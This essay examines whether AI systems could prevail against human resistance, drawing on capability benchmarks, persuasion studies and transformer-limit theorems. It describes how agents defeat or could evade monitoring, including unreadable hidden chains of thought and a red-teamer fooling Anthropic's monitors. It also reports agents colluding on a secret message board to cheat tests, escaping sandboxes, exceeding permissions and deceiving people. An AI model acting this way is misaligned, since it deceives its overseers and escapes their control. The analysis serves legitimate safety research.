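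A developer can use human or AI graders instead, but their mistakes make learning slower. Suppose a grader compares each attempt with some standard and gives the correct verdict with probability q. A good attempt earns a reward more often than a bad one by 2q − 1, and the number of attempts needed to detect that difference is roughly proportional to

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

A grader that is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 100 times as many attempts as one that is right 95% of the time. This assumes the errors are random. If the grader consistently prefers confident writing, more attempts will not help, because the model will learn to sound confident.

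The philosophy result matters because a model that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones could grade another model's reasoning, giving developers a cheap source of rewards for work that is hard to check. A model that grades worse than humans can still be useful for this, but it would pass some of its errors on to the model it trains.

Progress so far broadly fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which uses a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, there is too little earlier data on that test to be confident.

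OpenAI's results fit this pattern less well. Its agents failed at three quarters of the complex inference tasks, even though programming tasks are usually easier to check than most kinds of work. They did well at checking training runs, which can involve judgment about whether an odd result matters. One likely reason for the failures is that complex inference code belongs to a large system that the agent does not know well, a problem that better rewards alone might not fix. METR's notes list such unfamiliar context as a separate difference between real work and METR's tasks, most of which need no prior knowledge of a codebase.

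### Is the gap closing?

AI systems' judgment is probably improving on a fixed set of tasks. The improvement in designing evaluations took about a year, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found Opus 5.5 more efficient than human experts at choosing AI experiments, though experiments in a test return answers fairly soon. The first two results would be hard to explain if models improved only where an automatic reward was available. Training on programming may teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as breaking up a problem or checking an assumption before relying on it.

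As evidence in the other direction, Naam notes that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Agents could still be getting better at judgment, since the horizon on benchmarks may simply be growing faster. But a doubling of the benchmark horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a company can hand over projects twice as long. METR similarly writes in its notes that an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

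The gap also moves because people keep finding ways to check more kinds of work. According to METR's notes, anything a computer can grade can become material for reinforcement learning. Once somebody builds a good automatic grader for business forecasts, for example, developers can train models on them, and forecasting stops being a judgment task in the relevant sense. As systems improve on today's judgment tasks, the tasks that remain may therefore be even harder to grade.

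Decisions about gaining power would tend to stay in that remainder, because an agent cannot practise taking over a country thousands of times and keep the approach that worked. It could practise in simulations, but the rewards would only be as good as the simulated officials, soldiers and rival states. The agent might still do well if judgment learned from business, diplomacy and research carries over. People rely on the same kind of transfer in new situations.

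Judgment on long projects will remain difficult to measure. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay hard to establish. Lee points out that we also struggle to judge human workers' performance on long, loosely defined projects. A poor test could therefore miss a model's good judgment, or an easily impressed grader could give a high score to a model that lacks it.

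### What a three-year horizon would mean

If the current trend continued, the benchmark horizon would reach three years in early 2029. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so three years is about 6,000 hours, or 7.2 doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 26 months. An AI system with a three-year horizon sounds as if it could carry out a three-year plan to gain power.

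METR explains in its notes why this would not follow. The tasks it describes were all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. None involved a multi-turn conversation with a human. So there was no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a human's job for three years alone, or only with a manager's usual feedback. The November update made the tasks longer and more open-ended, but a longer self-contained task still does not test whether an agent can keep allies, replace a bankrupt supplier or abandon a goal that has become unreachable.

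Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. According to the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Models have improved since then, but a horizon for software would still be weak evidence of the horizon for running a political party, which nobody has measured.

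A shorter horizon might be enough for some strategies. A system could divide a three-year project into week-long tasks, check the results and redo the tasks that failed, so errors need not build up. Tasks of that length are within reach of current agents if the tasks resemble METR's. METR's time horizon is much weaker evidence of whether agents can coordinate such a series, which includes noticing when a completed task has not helped the project.

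## Can current systems prevail against people who resist them?

A security team, a political rival or an enemy general would change plans to stop an AI agent, unlike a faulty program that the agent is repairing. By late 2026, AI agents could break into a well-built computer network and out-argue champion debaters. But few published experiments have pitted them against people who could notice what they were doing and respond, and an assessment that considered such a response found serious weaknesses.

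### A hardened network with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected to challenge AI agents for some time. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

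Zero Energy imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations, AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find. This time it left none and followed many standard defensive practices, so the models had to find a way through that the builders had overlooked. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

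GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI says more time or different prompting might have helped. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a smaller, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only 3 of its 10 attempts.

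Twelve successes in twelve runs are impressive but do not establish near-certain success. A model with a true success rate of 78% would produce the same record about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 99% matters little to someone who can run the model again, but a great deal to an intruder who gets one attempt before the target raises the alarm.

AISI was particularly struck that the models treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had not seen this in its simulations before. This ability is useful against opponents, because an agent that knew only familiar techniques would run out of options against anyone who had prepared for them.

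Several conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking. This matters for predicting what the public could do with the models, but less for measuring ability, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it.

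If a security team were defending the network, an intruder's success would depend partly on its speed. Suppose the team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. The chance of remaining unnoticed for T hours is then 0.95^T, which is 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and 11% for GPT-6 Astra's. The two models look equally reliable in AISI's results, but the newer one would succeed about four times as often against such a team. The real detection rate would depend on how easy the model was to notice, and a model that works by trial and error may be quite easy to notice.

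AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold. This will correct the set-up error, but testing whether the models can stay hidden would require live defenders.

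Results against real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. GPT-6 Astra compromised Zero Energy in every completed run but failed most of the medium and hard challenges, so its success against one hardened target is weak evidence that it would succeed against all of them.

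Criminals have not needed such advanced abilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new kind of weakness. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's David Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If Chismon is right, the "defender's window" that OpenAI describes may be narrower than the company hopes.

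### Winning an argument

Persuasion experiments do involve a person who can disagree. The largest of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

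Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat about a neutral topic.

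| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered bonuses of up to £1,000 as an incentive to win. In the test reported in the last row, debaters also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key points in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

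The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it could supply. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where the AI would have to deliver information at the speed of speech, but an AI system could often choose to write instead.

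In the final experiment, which used real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. This counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. However, donating to a respected children's charity is a small sacrifice for a cause most people already approve of, so this was a much easier test than persuading a bank employee to hand over the keys to the vault.

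People in such experiments have also agreed to spend time discussing a topic someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to bring up the topic itself during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight. In one group, the assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

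Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by about 21.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade. Only 60% of its users had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage this. If the assistant influenced only those users, its effect on them was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference, and a few passing remarks seem to be much weaker than a sustained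 argument.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. This is less reassuring if an AI system needs to influence particular people, because it could write to them directly instead of waiting for them to raise the subject. But it would then have to argue openly, which would make the attempt easier to notice and oppose. Persuasion and concealment can therefore conflict, although RAND's extinction study combined them in one requirement.

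How long the effects last is less certain. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had the assistant praise social media to people they had paid to discuss it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. At that rate, half of the original effect would be gone after about four weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found an effect after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). These periods are long enough to influence an election or a boardroom vote, but an AI system that needed support for years would have to keep persuading people.

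### Keeping allies

Building a coalition takes more than changing opinions. A general who comes to agree with an AI system about military spending has not agreed to help it, and may change sides when a rival makes a better offer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, each participant talked to either an AI or a human, so neither had to answer the other's arguments. Allies would have months to compare what the system told them and discover false claims. A system that gave up accuracy to be more persuasive, as the models in the 2025 experiments did, could lose their trust when it needed their help.

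An AI system faces another difficulty because people can switch it off. Suppose an ally receives a fixed benefit each month for as long as the system is running, and there is a chance s every month that somebody shuts it down. The ally can then expect

(1 − s)/s

more months of benefits. With a 20% monthly chance of shutdown, that is only 4 months, but with a 2% chance it is 49. An ally who could sell the secret for the equivalent of ten months' benefits would gain by betraying the first system but not the second. Real allies might also act out of fear or conviction, and the system could pay them in advance. Still, an AI system may be most in need of allies while its position is insecure, which is also when it has least to offer them.

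The board game Diplomacy is a partial test of whether an AI system can prevail against people who resist it. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so any of them can break a promise without warning. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022, but it combined a language model with a separate planning program designed for the game. The rules also guarantee every player a role in the game, whereas an AI system trying to recruit generals would first have to persuade them to deal with it.

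### Opponents in a nuclear crisis

General-purpose models can now reason about opponents without a planning program built for a particular game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models signalled intentions they did not plan to follow, though they had not been instructed to deceive. They also reasoned about what their opponent believed, predicted its next move, and assessed their own strategic abilities before deciding how to act.

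These are some of the abilities an AI system would need to act against opposition, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot represent an opponent at all. But a model can reason about an opponent in a sophisticated way and still be wrong. An experimenter could test a model's accuracy by recording the probabilities it gives to its opponent's possible moves and comparing them with what the opponent does. Human opponents would make the test more informative, because language models learn from much of the same text and may be unusually good at predicting one another.

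The models also behaved in ways that would be poor strategy in many real crises. None of them chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Human leaders sometimes back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did in 1962 when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba. The Soviet Union survived that crisis with most of its power intact. A system that never retreats might frighten some opponents into giving way, but an opponent who understood it could draw it into fights it was bound to lose.

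Threats often failed in the simulations too. In the simplest account of deterrence, a leader gives way when

c × W > Y,

where c is the probability that the opponent will carry out a threat, W is the damage if it does, and Y is the cost of giving way. Making threats more credible raises c and should therefore produce more concessions. Payne found that threats more often led to counter-escalation than compliance, and that conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. One possible explanation is that the formula leaves out the option of striking first, which becomes more attractive when the other side's threats are believable. Another is that the models simply put too high a price on backing down. If so, better training might correct the error, so the result is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

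Strategic nuclear attacks were rare in Payne's simulations but did occur, which fits Sotala's point that starting a world war is easier than keeping power.

### Hiding from the company that runs you

An AI agent that escaped human control would probably first face resistance inside the company that developed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it running. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

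METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) states the first part of METR's conclusion more strongly than METR did, by dropping the word "plausibly".

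Agents did well on tasks where they could easily check their own progress. They could find security flaws or rebuild complex software, work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. When METR tested how well agents could act without being noticed, the agents made obvious mistakes, such as drawing attention to suspicious actions or giving incoherent justifications.

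One test measured strategic judgment directly. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI and compiled 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. This result rules out strong judgment on this task, but 32 items are too few to rule out modest judgment. A model that guessed on every item would usually score between 11 and 21, while one able to answer 60% correctly would average about 19.

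Commercial tests revealed similar weaknesses. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000 and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop, and according to 80,000 Hours, it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. An agent that cannot run a shop would struggle to acquire Bostrom's superpower of economic productivity, or to pay for the machines that a growing rogue deployment would need.

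Rein was much better than the models at defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. But METR notes that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes and brainstorming. Current models are roughly in the position of someone whose notes are also monitored, because they need a written chain of thought for hard problems. METR considers it impossible for each company's most capable model to carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without one.

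Current architectures do seem to limit strategic action against people who resist it, because a model that needs a long and careful plan has to write much of it down, where defenders may be able to read it. This makes the plan harder to keep secret but has little effect on how good it can be. The limit would matter less if models could word their plans misleadingly, if a new design let them reason at length without words, or if nobody checked what they had written.

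A human investigation would be harder to survive than automated monitoring. An agent would have to avoid leaving suspicious traces in activity logs, bills and other records, and keep those records consistent with one another. Rein estimated that monitoring might miss an individual rogue action, but that an agent taking enough actions to achieve anything meaningful would be caught within days or at most weeks. Before then it might prepare for later sabotage, although the company could reverse most of those preparations after discovering them.

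METR reported that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a single task has no reason to plan for what happens afterwards, so these cases provide limited evidence about whether agents could prevail against people who resist them.

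The assessment had some weaknesses. A company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information, so the four participants could have been unusually willing to accept scrutiny or unusually confident about what METR would find. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

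A more important reason for caution is the age of METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth, which is out of date for the best models. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. The Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy test confirms that agents have since become much better at breaking into networks. The test does not show whether they have improved similarly at hiding, because nobody was investigating them.

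### What the incidents of 2026 show

In the months after METR's assessment, AI agents escaped from test environments at several organisations. Martin reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems that summer while undergoing security tests, in most cases by basic means.

The events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face are the most relevant to strategy because several agents cooperated. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), in the spring OpenAI's models were supposed to be answering questions that tested their cybersecurity abilities, but they began colluding on how to cheat. They set up a secret internal message board to exchange notes and ideas, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the board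 came back after it was wiped.

This goes further than Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread through a record the researcher had supplied. Here, the agents created their own means of communication, which makes Karnofsky's suggestion that AI copies could coordinate by emailing each other seem more realistic. But these agents shared the simple goal of cheating on a test, and did not have to agree on how to divide power, wait years for a reward or keep a partner from defecting. A message board also leaves a written record, so the agents may have gone undetected for weeks more because people were not watching closely than because the agents were good at concealment.

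AISI, whose job is to measure dangerous AI abilities, has failed to contain them completely. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation, it found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software or services that the target relies on.

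Some observers saw the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot", a phrase used in the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company AMI Labs builds world models for industry, disagrees. He says in Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor human oversight and a weak grasp of cybersecurity at many AI companies.

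LeCun is largely right about the defences. If most of the models got out by basic means, their escapes are much weaker evidence of exceptional hacking ability than the Zero Energy result is. The claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is less convincing. OpenAI wanted its models to answer test questions, and they organised a way to avoid answering them. People had given them a goal and a reason to attack computers, but had not asked them to cheat, share notes secretly or break into another company.

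A badly designed test environment resembles real organisations in some respects. Many organisations have exposed passwords, outdated software and too few people monitoring their systems, and the NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests that familiar weaknesses are often enough for an attack to succeed. An AI system seeking computing power or money would not need to defeat the best-defended company if it could find a careless one. This would not give it a decisive advantage, because it would still have to survive once governments and better-prepared companies began looking for it.

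If companies isolated their test environments better and the incidents stopped, that would support LeCun's view that the incidents were mainly failures of engineering, though the agents themselves might not have changed. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A secure environment can keep such activity away from real victims. But companies cannot isolate agents that work for businesses as completely as agents in a test, because working agents need access to email, payment systems and other people's software.

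## Do mathematical results rule these abilities out for transformers?

Some problems take more steps than a transformer's fixed number of layers can perform in a single pass. Theorems about this limit are the best available support for the claim that a transformer lacks some ability regardless of training. But they only rule out solving such problems in a single pass, which is much narrower than ruling out planning or strategy.

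### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Suppose someone puts five cups in a row, hides a coin under the first and then swaps pairs of cups. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the coin to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough to find the coin. The obvious method is to follow the coin through every swap in turn, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps.

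A transformer can shorten this by working in parallel. One layer could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next could combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Ten layers would handle about 1,000 swaps, and 20 layers about a million. But a given network has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails on a long enough list.

Computer scientists study such limits by comparing a transformer with a circuit of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n³. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately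 can solve only problems in TC0. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC0, but tracking the cups is not if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class in which the depth can grow with the logarithm of n, as it does in the pairing method. Most experts believe that TC0 is smaller, but this is unproven. Under a similar assumption, a transformer that answers immediately cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, which is a very simple form of planning.

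A problem can be outside TC0 because of a few unusually hard cases, so a transformer might still get nearly all cases right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, extended the limits to average accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach, and prove that no training method can get a transformer above it without a useful chain of thought. One of their tasks resembles the cups, except that each move is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long lists of moves, the ceiling is 1 in 60, no better than guessing. This result still depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1.

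He and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Networks that wrote down the running result after every move were right every time, even with 128 moves. When the researchers replaced that writing with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Networks that never wrote anything down could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. So the limit appears in practice at modest lengths, at least in small networks.

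### What a written chain adds

On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun calls the reasoning of language models primitive because they spend the same amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. The computation per token is fixed, but a model that writes before it answers can use more tokens on a harder question. In the cups example, it can write down the coin's position after each swap, so the network only has to work out the effect of one swap at a time.

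Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths. The limits in the first two rows assume the standard conjectures.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, so not the cups |
| About log n (10 steps for n = 1,000) | At most slightly more, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, including the cups |
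| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a different method to reach a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer writing T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, each written token records the output of one gate, and later steps look back at the tokens they need. They also trained small models on three tasks that theorists think require step-by-step work. Without a chain of thought, the models needed many layers or failed completely. With one, they succeeded if they had more than a small number of layers.

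In these theorems, "can" means that suitable weights exist. The researchers construct them by hand, usually for an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, assume attention that is split equally among the chosen tokens and ignores all others, a slightly modified form of normalisation, and arithmetic that becomes more precise as the text gets longer. Training a real network may never produce such weights. A study by He and colleagues found an example in a different rearrangement task, where a shallow circuit could be right every time but their trained networks, answering without a chain, were right only a quarter of the time. The theory also does not rule out a perfect score on the 60-rearrangement task, but the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, even with its full chain, solved just 62% of four-move problems and 29% of eight-move problems.

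The number of tokens can also be a practical obstacle. Older proofs had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that must move along a tape to reach its data. A program that takes t steps on a normal computer could require around t² tokens this way. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, reduced this to roughly t × (log t)² for three variants of the transformer. One uses a wider network for longer problems, another reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and the third adds a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from token to token.

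For a program of a million steps, the improvement reduces the number of tokens from about a trillion to about 400 million, ignoring constant factors. At $10 per million tokens, the cost falls from $10 million to $4,000. An ordinary computer could run the same program in about a millisecond, so an agent with access to one would do better to write the program and run it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models which failed to write out every move of a long puzzle could write a Python function that produced the solution.

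### The chain does not have to be readable

METR concluded that the leading models cannot do long serial reasoning without a chain of thought, based on information about the models' architecture and their performance without reasoning on four benchmarks. This agrees with the theorems. But under the theorems, the model only needs to pass information from one step to the next, and He et al. stress that the chain does not have to be honest or readable by humans.

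This matters for concealment because a model could in principle carry its reasoning forward as lists of numbers instead of text, as in one of the variants that Li, Svete and colleagues studied. According to He and colleagues, a fixed number of these hidden steps would not remove the old limit, but a number that grew with the problem's size could replace a written chain of reasoning.

He and colleagues also identify a limit on the monitor. A monitor that judges a chain in a single pass can check it only if each step follows from earlier ones by a shallow computation. If the chain leaves out a long calculation, the monitor would have to redo it, and it cannot do that in one pass. A monitor that writes out its own reasoning does not have this limit, but it takes more compute.

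### Combining two facts

Some theorems concern how much information can move through a transformer rather than how many steps it can take. Suppose a prompt lists many people's mothers and then those mothers' professions, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to combine two functions, first finding that John's mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably when the lists are long enough.

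The proof treats the layer as a conversation in which one participant, Faye, knows everybody's profession and another, Xavier, has to give the answer. Listing n professions completely takes about n log₂ n bits, if there are also n possible professions. But a layer with H attention heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number can pass only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye to Xavier. If that is too few, two different lists of professions will sometimes produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is right. When the shortfall is R bits, the layer gives a wrong answer with a probability of at least

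R / (3n log₂ n).

For a layer with 100 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the channel holds 206,400 bits, enough for about 15,000 people. With 30,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18%, and this minimum approaches one third as the list grows.

The theorem assumes a one-layer network that answers immediately, and it assumes the facts are random. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers. A short chain of thought should also help, because the model can first write "Helen" and then look up Helen's profession. They prove that a single layer needs more written steps when it has to combine many functions in a row, and that the minimum number of steps grows with the square root of n/(Hdp). For a million facts and the layer above, that square root is only about two, and a constant factor makes the minimum even smaller.

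*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) later proved that a network with L layers cannot combine L functions in sequence if Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)). The proof does not assume any unproven conjecture. The task becomes easy with one more layer, or for a one-layer network that writes out L steps.

Their theorem is important because it proves that depth matters, but it does not apply to any prompt that anyone could write. With the head sizes above and two layers, the condition holds only when n is at least about 10^1,360, whereas the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. A sharper proof might lower this threshold, and real networks could well fail at much smaller n, but the theorem alone does not explain a model's mistake on a two-page document.

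Peng and colleagues recount a similar, earlier case. A 2020 theorem showed that transformers cannot recognise simple patterns, such as whether a sentence has an even number of negations. Other researchers then built transformers that did so reliably at all practical lengths.

Using a different architecture would not necessarily remove these limits. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar result about combining functions for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer that compresses what it has read into a running summary.

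### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument is about reliability. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed", and that fixing them would require a major redesign. He was still making the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

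The arithmetic is correct. A model that makes one error per 1,000 tokens would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999^10,000) of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Agents that work for hours write far more than that, so if the formula described them, almost none of their longer projects would succeed.

If the system immediately detects and corrects a share r of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n. It gives the following results for the same e and n.

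| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing with no unrepaired error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0045% |
| 50% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Immediate repair only postpones the collapse. At a 90% repair rate, a project of 100,000 tokens has the same poor chance as one of 10,000 tokens with no repair. Later repair changes the result more fundamentally. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which a system can go off track and later return. If c is the chance of returning at each token, the long-run probability of being on track is

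c / (c + e).

With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, this is 91%, whether the system has written 10,000 tokens or 10 million. The errors are as frequent as before and still independent, but they are no longer permanent. LeCun's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that errors are permanent.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is also accurate only if errors are independent. LeCun called that assumption "very strong" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If the ten errors expected in 10,000 tokens usually came in bursts of ten, the chance of making no errors would be about 37%, even without any repair. That chance would still shrink exponentially as the text got longer.

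### Can models repair their own errors?

A programming agent can run tests, find that its program fails and try again. Without an outside check, models correct their errors much less reliably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without help and the strongest model only 16.7%. At those rates, the chance of completing 10,000 tokens correctly would still be below 0.1%. The models in that comparison are old, and the strongest made far fewer errors, so its errors may have been harder to spot. Still, LeCun's argument applies more strongly to judgment tasks, which have no equivalent of a failed test to reveal a mistake.

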